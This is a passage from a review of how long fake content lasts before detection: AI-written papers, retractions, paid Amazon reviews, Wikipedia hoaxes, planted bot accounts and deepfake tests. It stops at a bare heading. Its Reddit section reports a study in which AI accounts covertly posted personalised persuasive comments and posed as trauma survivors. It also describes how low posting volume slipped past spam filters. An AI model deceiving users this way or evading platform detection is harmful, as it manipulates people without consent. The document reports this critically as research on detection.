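Some authors paste a chatbot's answer into a paper without reading it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville keeps a collection, Academ-AI, of papers in which this seems to have happened. Glynn searched Google Scholar for expressions such as "as an AI language model", added cases from a list kept by Retraction Watch, and read each result to rule out innocent uses (Glynn, 2024, *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*).

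Almost half of the first 500 papers referred to the date the chatbot's knowledge ended. Nearly a third contained a version of "Certainly, here is". In 58, the authors had copied the words "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. About a fifth of the 500 came from major publishers, almost all of which required authors to declare their use of AI.

Only 15 of the 500 papers (3%) had received any correction, including six full retractions. Journals altered five papers without formal notice, and later issued a formal correction for one of them. For the 11 papers with a formal retraction or correction, the median delay from publication was 104 days. The shortest delay was three days, for an article with an AI-generated picture of a rat with impossible genitals.

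The 104-day figure is not a reliable estimate of how long such papers usually go uncorrected. It leaves out the 485 papers with no correction, and Glynn collected the data within about two years of ChatGPT's release, too early for very long delays to show up. Some of the publication dates are also doubtful. Thirty-four papers are dated before 2022, when ChatGPT was not yet available, and Glynn warns that unscrupulous publishers can falsify dates, which would make any delay calculated from them meaningless.

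Any careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with these papers, although one unfamiliar with how chatbots write might have mistaken a stray phrase for poor editing. In a *PLOS ONE* article, the phrase "regenerate response" got past reviewers and copy editors in the reference list. It prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references turned out not to exist. Perhaps nobody would have checked the references if the phrase had been deleted before publication.

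Only one of the five formal corrections, excluding retractions, brought the article into line with the publisher's own rules on declaring AI. In another case, the journal announced that it had updated the acknowledgements to disclose the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found no disclosure in the article, and the chatbot's text was still there.

### How long retraction takes

Retraction statistics give bigger samples, but they combine the time before anyone noticed a problem with the time the journal then took to act. They also cover only papers that somebody eventually caught. The figures below all measure time from publication.

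| Delay | Papers behind it |
|---|---|
| 550 days (median) | 335 retracted journal articles about AI |
| About 600 days (median) | Retractions linked to computer-generated content |
| 672 days (median) | 3,974 retractions for various reasons |
| 1,045 days (mean) | 25,480 retractions of all kinds |

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* searched the Scopus database for retracted articles whose main subject was AI, machine learning or a related technique, whether or not AI had written them. Its figure of 550 days is therefore not the time it takes to catch an AI-written paper, though it is often quoted that way. In just two of the 335 cases, the stated reasons for retraction included the authors' admission that they had used AI to prepare the article. The most common reason was compromised peer review.

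The 600-day figure is closer to the subject, but its support is weaker than it seems. *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026), a preprint, took its cases from the Retraction Watch database, which lists "Computer-Aided Content or Computer-Generated Content" as a reason for retraction. Its abstract gives a median of about 600 days for "AI-driven" retractions. However, its detailed results are medians for whole universities and countries, and they apparently cover all retractions, not only those with that tag. The median is 632 days for Saveetha University in India and 574.5 days for Shandong First Medical University in China. For Sichuan Normal University, where computer-generated content is also a leading reason, the table gives a median of 1,238 days, but the text puts it between 570 and 640. China as a whole, with the same leading reason, has a median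 of 850 days.

The preprint also selected its AI cases by when the papers were retracted, from November 2022 onwards, rather than when they were written. A paper retracted in January 2024 after 600 days would have come out in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. If its text was machine-generated, it probably came from an older tool, such as software that swaps words for synonyms.

The tag has become common, appearing on 23.6% of 2025 retractions in Sokolov's count. Some of those papers may have been written with older tools, and the figure does not show how long any of them had been in print.

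The 1,045 days is a mean and the other figures are medians, so the table doesn't show that journals catch machine-written papers almost twice as fast as other bad papers. The preprint does compare its 600 days with more than 1,300 days in the United States and Japan, where image and data problems dominate. Those cases take longer to investigate, but they also include papers from long before chatbots existed, for which longer delays were possible.

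### When one investigation ends hundreds of delays

Publishers often find bad papers in batches. Someone looks into a journal, a conference or a special issue (a themed collection, usually run by guest editors), and the publisher then retracts everything suspicious in it. Because of this batch discovery, the delay before a paper is retracted depends partly on when someone investigates its batch.

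When an investigator audits papers already published, the detection delay mainly reflects when the audit started. Suppose a journal publishes one fake paper a month for two years, and an investigator then reads every issue and finds them all. The oldest fake has gone undetected for 24 months and the newest for one month, and the median is 12.5 months. If the investigator had started a year later, the median would have been 24.5 months, although the papers would have been no harder to recognise.

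Cabanac and his colleagues searched for "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that appear when software rewords copied text to evade plagiarism checks, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. By the time they published their findings in 2021, Elsevier's journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had accumulated about 400 problematic articles, and Elsevier asked experts to reassess all of them. Springer's *Arabian Journal of Geosciences* had published more than 400 such articles. In both journals, the time editors spent assessing papers had dropped abruptly, which the publishers could have noticed from their own records without reading the articles.

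IEEE withdrew 400 conference papers at once in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023). Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, withdrew more than 11,000 articles after investigators found organised manipulation of peer review.

The statistics above show signs of the same process. In the review of retracted articles about AI, 82% had appeared in special issues. More of the articles were published in 2022 than in any other year, and almost half were retracted in 2023. The median of 550 days is about what we would expect if publishers went through many of 2022's special issues in a single campaign the following year.

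In the preprint's tables, Russia, Uzbekistan and Don State Technical University in Russia all have a median delay of exactly 490 days. Separate investigations are unlikely to agree to the day, so a large share of these retractions probably came from conference proceedings or journal issues that a publisher released on one date and withdrew on another. The leading reasons for these retractions were problems with the article and its references, not computer-generated content. The preprint proposes batch detection as the explanation for its cluster around 600 days. This seems right, but the tables suggest that batches are common in retractions generally, not just in those involving AI.

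A new detection method can expose papers of any age across thousands of journals on the same day. Each tortured phrase added to the Problematic Paper Screener, the public website that runs Cabanac's searches, can do this. The site used 276 such phrases in October 2021, and its list has since grown to 6,545, according to its *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*.

A match in the software is only a suspicion, though. Of the 2,088 suspect papers on the site in October 2021, people had confirmed 744 as problematic and had not yet read the other 1,344. Under the definition of detection latency used here, those 1,344 still counted as undetected, even though their titles were on a public list of suspects.

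Batch retractions also make samples look larger than they are. Four hundred retractions from one investigation provide little more information about how long discovery takes than a single retraction would, because one decision to investigate ended all 400 delays. It would be better to estimate the typical delay by counting investigations instead of retractions, although this leaves far fewer cases than the thousands of retractions reported in headlines.

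## Product reviews and Wikipedia hoaxes followed from creation to removal

When an audit uncovers old fakes, the measured delay depends heavily on when someone chose to look. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by learning when the fakes appeared from a source independent of their discovery. Two studies come close to this. In one, researchers watched Amazon sellers recruit paid reviewers, then recorded which reviews Amazon took down. The other used Wikipedia's logs, which record the time of each step in an article's history.

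The researchers who studied Amazon also chose their products without knowing whether Amazon would catch the paid reviews, so their data include products whose paid reviews stayed up.

### Watching sellers buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied the trade in fake Amazon reviews in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". In 2020 there were about 23 such groups on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each. A seller posted a picture of a product, a group member bought it on Amazon and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

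Sellers tried to avoid detection. They told reviewers to find the product by searching for keywords on Amazon instead of following a link, and usually told them to wait ten days before posting the review. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the groups and picked posts more or less at random. They found each product on Amazon and noted when the seller had first and last advertised for reviewers. The sample came to about 1,500 products. The researchers collected each product's new reviews every day and its full list of reviews at longer intervals, to see which had disappeared.

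The Facebook posts show that a seller was buying reviews, even if Amazon never noticed. But they identify only products, and an outsider could not tell which of a product's reviews the seller had paid for.

### How much Amazon deleted, and how late

Accounts of the study give different figures for the share of reviews that Amazon deleted. The 2021 working paper by He and colleagues gives "roughly half" in its introduction and 43% in its detailed results. An article by the researchers on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website gives "around 40%". The 43% is the calculated figure, and the other two are probably loose roundings of it.

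More importantly, the 43% is the average share of all the products' reviews that disappeared, including honest ones, although the article applies it to fake reviews. Products whose sellers the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers lost 23% of their reviews. Nobody outside Amazon therefore knows what share of the paid reviews it caught. Amazon does seem to have targeted the right kind of review, since the deleted ones averaged 4.65 stars, against 4.24 for the rest, and had almost twice as many photographs.

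The deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, but the median was 53 days, so a minority of very late deletions must have raised the mean. Both figures leave out reviews that were still online when data collection ended. Some of those were presumably paid for, in which case the typical paid review lasted longer than 53 days. Like retraction dates, the figures also combine the time it took to detect the problem with the time it took to act on it.

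As with retractions, some deletions came in batches. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and He and colleagues found that the deletions were concentrated among particular reviewers rather than products. This suggests that Amazon identified suspicious accounts and then deleted much of what they had written, whatever its age.

### What sellers gained in the meantime

Recruiting campaigns lasted a median of six days and a mean of 23. When a campaign began, the product's average weekly rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The rating started to fall after two weeks and was almost back to its earlier level after four. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20 and were still above their earlier level after four weeks, but fell once the seller stopped recruiting.

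Half of the deleted reviews were therefore still up after the temporary rise in ratings had ended, so the seller had already received most of the benefit by the time Amazon removed them.

A seller doesn't need many extra sales to make a profit. He and colleagues worked out how many would cover the cost of one paid review, leaving aside the risk of punishment. Suppose Amazon takes a commission of 8%, and write λ for the share of the price that remains after production costs. The break-even number of extra sales is then:

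(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

To find how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of a paid review, divide that cost by the profit on an ordinary sale, with both expressed as shares of the price. The cost includes making the free product, sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller needs 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Paid reviews are therefore most attractive to sellers of cheaply made goods, who can recover the cost long before the review is deleted after 53 days.

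Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising during a campaign, so the extra sales might not have come from the reviews. To check, the researchers compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around the time of the March purge with about 1,300 whose sellers had recruited at other times. The 74 products gained hardly any reviews, and their sales rank (their place in Amazon's best-seller list, where a lower number is better) got worse by about 22%. The other products' rank improved by about 16%.

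The group has only 74 products, and their sellers were recruiting just as the pandemic changed what Americans bought. The analysis adjusts for changes that affected all products in the same week, but not for a sudden shift in demand for particular kinds of product. Even so, the result suggests that deletion during the campaign can remove most of the benefit.

The products kept their improved position in Amazon's search results for months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even as Amazon deleted many of their reviews. The researchers saw little sign that Amazon banned sellers or removed products for buying reviews. Customers reacted more visibly. Two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of ratings were one-star among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when it began.

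### AI-written reviews

The paid reviews in this study came from real customers before ChatGPT existed, so it is unclear whether AI-written reviews would last longer. A chatbot can produce any number of fluent reviews, but it can't by itself supply an account with a believable history. Amazon says its detection models use sign-in activity, review history and links between accounts, none of which better writing would change.

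No comparable study seems to have followed AI-written reviews from posting to removal. The best recent evidence that such reviews get past filters is indirect. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analysed 13.8 million reviews posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. It compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a real transaction, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake, in the days around each OpenAI model release or price cut. It did not try to identify individual AI-written reviews.

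In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. Most of the effect came from new models and little from price cuts. Lerman and colleagues think firms were most likely using AI to attack competitors.

This is the opposite of what sellers did on Amazon, and the difference in cost may explain why. A seller would have to pay a rival full price for a product to post a verified one-star review of it on Amazon, while an unverified review on Trustpilot requires no purchase. Another possibility, which Lerman and colleagues acknowledge, is that Trustpilot's filter removes fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, leaving a larger share of complaints. Some of the change could also come from real customers who used a chatbot to write their complaints. Since the method measures shifts in totals,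 it can't show how long any one review stayed up or what share of all reviews AI wrote.

### What the platforms count

Review platforms publish their own large totals, but these often combine reviews that a filter blocked before publication with reviews removed afterward, and only those removed afterward can have a detection latency.

The figures below come from Amazon and from Tripadvisor (2025), with a detail about complaints taken from NBC DFW's reporting. The Google Maps figures come from Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* and Samantaray's (2026) *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* gives the Trustpilot total.

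| Platform and year | Stopped before posting | Removed after posting | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 7.3% of 31.1 million reviews, by software | About 68,000 after members disputed them | 2.7 million fraudulent; 214,000 AI-written |
| Google Maps, 2024 | – | – | 240 million, the "vast majority" before anyone saw them |
| Google Maps, 2025 | – | – | 292 million |
| Amazon, 2024 | More than 275 million | – | – |
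| Amazon, 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" | – | – |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | – | – | 4.5 million, 90% of them by software |

None of these sources gives the length of time that reviews stayed up before the platform removed them. The totals also don't show how many fakes got through. Google's count rose by more than a fifth in a year, which could mean that people submitted more fakes, that the filters improved, or both.

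Tripadvisor's count of 214,000 AI-written reviews, about 0.7% of the reviews it received, includes only those it recognised. Not all of them were necessarily fraudulent, because Tripadvisor says it removes AI-written reviews to avoid a "sea of sameness", and that could include a review by a guest who used a chatbot to describe a real stay. Members disputed 244,000 reviews of all kinds, and Tripadvisor left 72% of those online. Some of the disputed reviews were probably honest ones that a business disliked, so a complaint cannot count as a detection.

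### Hoax articles on Wikipedia

Kumar and Shah took their statistics on Wikipedia hoaxes from *Disinformation on the Web*, an earlier study by Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016). It covers 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion.

Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new Wikipedia articles in a process called patrol. They reach 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. The study measures how long a hoax survives from the time it is patrolled. Once someone flags a hoax, 88% of deletions follow within a day.

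Editors caught the first 90% of the hoaxes during patrol, and detection slowed sharply after that. The last column of this table is calculated from the percentages in the other two.

| Period after patrol | Not yet flagged at the start | Not yet flagged at the end | Average detection hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100% | 8% | 92% |
| Rest of the first week | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Rest of the first month | 6% | 4% | 2% |
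| Rest of the first year | 4% | 1% | 0.4% |

The longer a hoax survived, the less likely it was to be detected on any given day. The toy example of five articles also had a falling detection hazard, but this one was measured on more than 20,000 real cases. A hoax that had survived its first day had a 90% chance of surviving another day, a 50% chance of surviving another month and an 18% chance of surviving another year.

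The true chance that a surviving hoax is detected in a given later month must be even lower, because the sample includes only hoaxes that someone had found. About 212 of them lasted more than a year. If another 212 hoaxes more than a year old were still undetected when the researchers collected their data, the share lasting more than a year would be about 2% instead of 1%.

Some hoaxes were still undetected when Kumar and colleagues trained software to recognise them and ran it on Wikipedia's entire revision history. The software flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been up for six years and 11 months. Another, about an invented children's author called Maurice Foxell, had lasted one year and seven months. An editor deleted each article after the researchers pointed it out.

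The sample also leaves out false statements inserted into articles about real subjects. Wikipedia has no label for these, so the researchers had no practical way to collect them. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the survival curve. According to Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*, the researchers saw most of the deleted articles under a non-disclosure agreement and could publish only 64 of the hoaxes.

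### Which hoaxes survived

Low readership may partly explain why some hoaxes lasted so long. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more views per day tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). If each reader had the same small chance of exposing a hoax, hoaxes should have collected about the same number of views before detection, however long they lasted. But the longer-lived ones collected more. Twenty-four had more than 10,000 views each. Some hoaxes must have been harder to recognise than others, or had less suspicious readers.

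Kumar and colleagues compared 301 "successful" hoaxes with hoaxes caught during patrol and with articles that nobody had ever flagged, to see what set the survivors apart. The successful hoaxes had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

| | Caught during patrol | Successful hoaxes | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 105 | 134 | 71 |
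| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Title already appeared in another article | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Author's account less than an hour old | 60% | 25% | 3% |

The successful hoaxes were long and looked like proper Wikipedia articles. A follow-up, *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), also found that hoaxes and legitimate articles differ in appearance but have similar numbers of links.

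Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their subject in other Wikipedia articles before creating the hoax. For 24% of the successful hoaxes, the first such mention appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5% for legitimate articles. Users who had not logged in made 45% of these first mentions, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers.

This doesn't prove that good formatting made the hoaxes last, since a hoax can also survive because the patroller was careless and few people read it afterwards. In a separate experiment, though, people who compared a hoax with a real article without searching the web also tended to suspect the shorter article with fewer links. They correctly picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

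Chatbots can easily produce long, tidily formatted articles, so patrollers can probably rely less on length and formatting than they could in 2016. An account's history and earlier mentions of the subject are harder to fake in a single step. There seems to be no published survival curve showing whether AI-written Wikipedia articles last longer. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used two detection tools to estimate that as many as 5% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, or about 145, contained significant AI-generated text. It doesn't give removal times for these articles, and an AI-written article can be accurate.

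### The same delay after the first check

Wikipedia's editors flagged 92% of the known hoaxes within a day, while Amazon took 53 days to delete half of the reviews it eventually deleted. Much of this gap arises because the delays are measured from publication, which comes before Wikipedia's first check but after Amazon's. Hoaxes that a Wikipedia volunteer catches at the first check therefore count as very short delays, while reviews that Amazon blocks at its first check are not in the data.

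A fairer comparison would begin after the first check on both Wikipedia and Amazon. Of the hoaxes that survived their first day, half lasted at least another month, which is not very different from Amazon's median of 53 days. Both figures cover only items that were eventually caught. In both systems, the first check seems to stop many fakes, and those that pass it often last for weeks.

Those weeks before removal matter more for reviews than for hoaxes. A paid review has most of its effect in the first month, so a platform that deletes it in the second prevents little of that effect. A hoax that gets about three views a day does its harm slowly, so an editor who deletes it after two months prevents most of the views it would have had over several years.

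Deleting a hoax does not remove it from works that have already copied it. At least one nonfiction book had listed "Jar'Edo Wens," a fake Aboriginal god, as real before editors exposed the hoax in March 2015.

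## Bot accounts in field experiments and platform removals

Sellers and hoaxers made the fake reviews and Wikipedia articles, so nobody could be sure of having found them all. Researchers who plant their own fakes know how many there are, including any that go undetected, and when each one went online.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit. As far as anyone knows, no readers detected this during those four months, but Reddit had restricted most of the team's accounts within two weeks.

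### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Someone posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum bans bots and AI-written text unless they are disclosed.

According to the researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For "generic" replies, the AI models were given only the post. For "personalized" ones, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style.

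For each reply, the software generated 16 candidates, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The winning reply was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The study's draft reports success rates of 9% to 18%, depending on the kind of reply, compared with about 3% for human commenters. According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

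Posters who awarded deltas were paying attention, since they had to read a reply and concede a point to award one. But readers were judging the arguments and had little reason to investigate who was making them.

The researchers' statement is still weaker evidence than it looks. When the moderators told members about the experiment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they added that the forum's Rule 3 would not apply to discussion of the fake AI accounts named in that post. A member who suspected one of these accounts in January may therefore have thought that the rule forbade saying so in public. Some of the readers could also have been bots, as *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) points out, and their silence would not be evidence of anything.

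Simon Willison (2025) quotes one comment in which an account called markusruscht claimed to have a wife whose parents had immigrated from El Salvador, then said a few sentences later that her mother was born in the United States. The researcher who checked the comment did not catch the contradiction.

Readers also had little chance to notice patterns across comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. These comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so someone reading a thread would normally have seen only one.

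As a group, the comments look unusual. About 75% appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience, whereas earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. This difference might have helped someone searching the forum for bots, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human ones from the same threads, and they used an AI model to label the comments. They also found that 93% of the comments disagreed with the poster or corrected them, but this is less useful for spotting bots because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster's view.

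### What Reddit's filters caught

The researchers told forum members that they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). An early press report, copied on the website Administrata, attributes the bans to automated spam filters. The numbers and the explanation both rest on what the researchers said, and Reddit does not seem to have published its own figures.

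If the researchers' numbers are right, the share of accounts that Reddit had not removed fell to 38% in two weeks and stayed there until the experiment ended. The remaining 13 accounts are right-censored, because the researchers revealed them before Reddit or its users had found them.

The bans also change what can be inferred from the lack of objections, because readers could not object to comments that the filters had hidden. They mostly saw comments from accounts that had already got past the software.

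It is debatable whether the filters recognised the accounts for what they were. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had been able to detect "many of these fake accounts". But he also said Reddit did not know about the experiment beforehand, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company learned of it only after it had ended. Both statements can be true if the software blocked accounts one at a time for looking like spam and nobody connected them. Reddit would then have stopped 62% of the accounts quickly without recognising the operation behind them.

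Nobody has explained why the filters missed the other 13, but their low volume may have been a factor. Together they made 10 to 15 posts a day, or about one each, in a forum that gets about 7,000, so a filter that looks for high volume would have had little to detect. A spokesperson later told Research Live that Reddit had refined its automated tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

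The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers on 17 March 2025. They waited 40 days, until 26 April, to tell members because they wanted to give the university time to answer their complaint. The 13 accounts were still active that day, and Reddit had banned them all by 28 April. The accounts were online for at least five months, but the moderators knew about them for the last six weeks.

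### The objections and the researchers' reply

The main objection was that forum members had not agreed to take part. The accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics committee. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

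The researchers apologised for the disruption but defended the design. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is testing an AI on them, and that bad actors would not ask for consent either. The ethics committee had advised them to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though it considered the risks minimal, and the team decided not to publish.

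An experiment as realistic as this one is unlikely to get approval again soon. Other researchers who planted bots were much more cautious, which makes it harder to apply their results to real campaigns.

### Other planted accounts

For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame opened accounts on eight platforms and wrote a script that logged in and published one post from each. Most of the posts contained only the word "test". The accounts were called "Test Platforms", except on the platforms owned by Meta, which require real names. The bots did not reply to anyone or like anything. The team checked the posts regularly from 10 June to 31 July 2024, saw no action against any of them, and concluded that every platform had failed to detect the bots.

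That conclusion is too harsh. Facebook and Instagram had each suspended three of the team's accounts before a fourth survived. In all, the team opened 13 accounts and lost six, not counting Threads, where accounts depend on Instagram ones. On Reddit, the bot posted in a private forum that the team had created, where it broke no rule. Radivojevic and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in a post that says "test" would identify it as AI-written. They suspect that frequent logins led to the suspensions.

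Platforms can be more likely to remove comments from an openly declared bot than from a hidden one. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI fact-checker that commented on YouTube videos from a profile that identified it as an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably because they contained links or because the account disclosed that it was an AI. If links were the reason, a covert bot could avoid the filter by leaving them out.

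The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, registered 28 fake accounts in 2025, four on each of seven platforms. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that after two months Bluesky had removed all four accounts and X had removed two. It mentions no other removals.

| Test | Accounts planted | Followed for | Still up at the end |
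|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2024–25 | 34 | About four months | 13 (38%) |
| Notre Dame, 2024, without Threads | 13 | About seven weeks | 7 (54%) |
| NATO StratCom COE, 2025 | 28 | Two months | 22 (79%) |

These percentages don't show that Reddit's filters are the best. The Notre Dame figure includes accounts that Facebook and Instagram suspended during setup, while the centre's 28 seem to leave out failed attempts, such as some new accounts that Facebook blocked straight away. Removal also depended on how an account was created. In a separate test, Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the centre had created with software, but those registered by hand lasted for two months.

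The samples are also tiny. With four accounts per platform, a single removal changes the survival rate by 25 percentage points. Researchers who plant accounts have the major advantage of knowing about every one, but they lose it if they report only the accounts that lasted.

### Buying fake likes and comments

The centre's main test covered far more accounts. Between September and November 2025, the centre paid ten commercial providers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers on 126 non-political posts that it had written or generated with AI. It identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered the engagement, then checked how many of the accounts and how much of the engagement remained.

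| Platform | Fake accounts left after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 4% | 70% |
| X | 18% | 43% |
| YouTube | 45% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 45% | 100% |
| Facebook | 61% | 79% |
| Instagram | 78% | 84% |
| TikTok | 96% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok's engagement, 68% in a table and 83% in the text. They describe TikTok's result as weak and group it with Instagram's, which fits the higher figure better.

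The report says that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. The 50.4% is an unweighted average of the seven platforms' removal rates, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed may differ. The increase is still large, and adding Bluesky to the test in 2025 barely changed the average.

Removing an account often leaves its effects in place. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted 96% of the bot accounts, but 70% of the engagement from all the bot accounts remained. On Bluesky, more than half of the accounts disappeared, but all of the engagement remained. A study that measures only the time until an account is removed would count these removals as successes, even though users could still see the inflated numbers.

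The test measures only how long the accounts went undetected after the purchase, so their total time undetected is unknown. The centre did not create these accounts, and some may have been running for years. The sample also excludes accounts that the platform had already deleted, since a provider can only sell the services of accounts that still exist. The test does not isolate AI either, because a simple script can click "like" and the report does not give the number of accounts that used AI to write their comments.

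Five weeks after the purchase, the centre reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms as an ordinary user would. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook removed the largest share. X and VKontakte removed the smallest, 2.5% and 2%, which is odd because they had removed the most accounts on their own. Perhaps they ignore most reports, or perhaps the accounts still up after five weeks were the ones their systems find hardest to tell from real users.

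TikTok responded differently when the centre contacted it directly. It removed the fake activity from the posts the centre had shown it, but left similar activity on the others. This suggests that TikTok could recognise the fakes and that much of the delay came from nobody checking the posts.

User reports led to even fewer removals in the past. NATO StratCom COE found in 2019 that more than 95% of the accounts it reported were still active three weeks later. That year's test covered 105 posts and 18,739 fake accounts on four platforms. Four in five purchased interactions were still online after four weeks, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook, Twitter And Google Are Still Failing To Tackle Manipulation*.

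### Crude spam and slower accounts

Older research on Twitter (now X) found a similar split between fakes that the platform caught quickly and fakes that lasted. Radivojevic and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Twitter suspended many simple fake followers, while more than 95% of complex spambots survived. They also cite a 2018 study in which researchers identified 849 bots in year-old data and found that Twitter had suspended 153 of them (18%).

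These studies predate chatbots, and X's enforcement has changed since, so their percentages are weak evidence about the platform today. They are now useful mainly as a reminder that a platform's median delay can be very short even if the platform never catches the carefully run accounts.

### What platforms publish about removals

Experiments that plant bot accounts are too small to show how long real campaigns last. Platforms and AI developers could measure this better from their own records, since a platform can look up when each account it removes was created and when it first posted.

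Little of this appears in the regular transparency reports that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reviewed. Meta reports how many fake accounts it removed from Facebook but not from Instagram. YouTube reports how many channels it removed for spam, misleading content or scams, and Bluesky gives annual totals for reasons such as spam and bot networks. X's latest report covered 2024. TikTok publishes the most, including separate disclosures about covert influence operations. These totals have the same limitations as the ones that review sites publish.

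AI developers can sometimes catch a campaign by noticing that a customer is using their model to write fake comments. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts at deceptive activity, and they note that such campaigns can fail to attract an audience. If a campaign has hardly any readers, the time until they notice it may not mean much.

Even a takedown report that dated the start and end of every network it listed would still be right-truncated, because it would leave out the networks that nobody had found yet. A takedown that removes thousands of accounts at once should count as one discovery, like a mass retraction.

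## Controlled tests of human readers and detection software

A fake that stays up for a year may have fooled many careful readers or may never have been read carefully, and its takedown date does not show which. Experiments can help separate these cases because the researchers decide who knows there is a fake to find.

### Readers who don't know there is a fake

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed 1,080 people in Britain five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips. Another saw four genuine clips and a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI. Neither group received a warning. Afterwards, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they noticed something unusual, so the deepfake made no measurable difference.

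A third group saw the deepfake after a warning that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone, while 45% picked more than one clip and so wrongly flagged at least one genuine video. Among those who picked a single clip, 39% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning helped a little, but most people still got it wrong. The experiment used only one deepfake, made by a visual effects artist, and the warning might have helped more with a cruder fake.

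Readers of everyday text often don't consider that AI may have written it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) studied how people judge the senders of AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. According to the University of Michigan, most of the more than 1,300 participants in the United States did not consider that a personal message might come from AI, even if they used AI for their own writing.

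Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content* describes a test in which researchers submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology classes at the University of Reading. The markers, who are supposed to look for cheating, flagged four as suspicious and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. We don't know how many they would have caught if someone had asked them about each script.

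### How often people are right when asked

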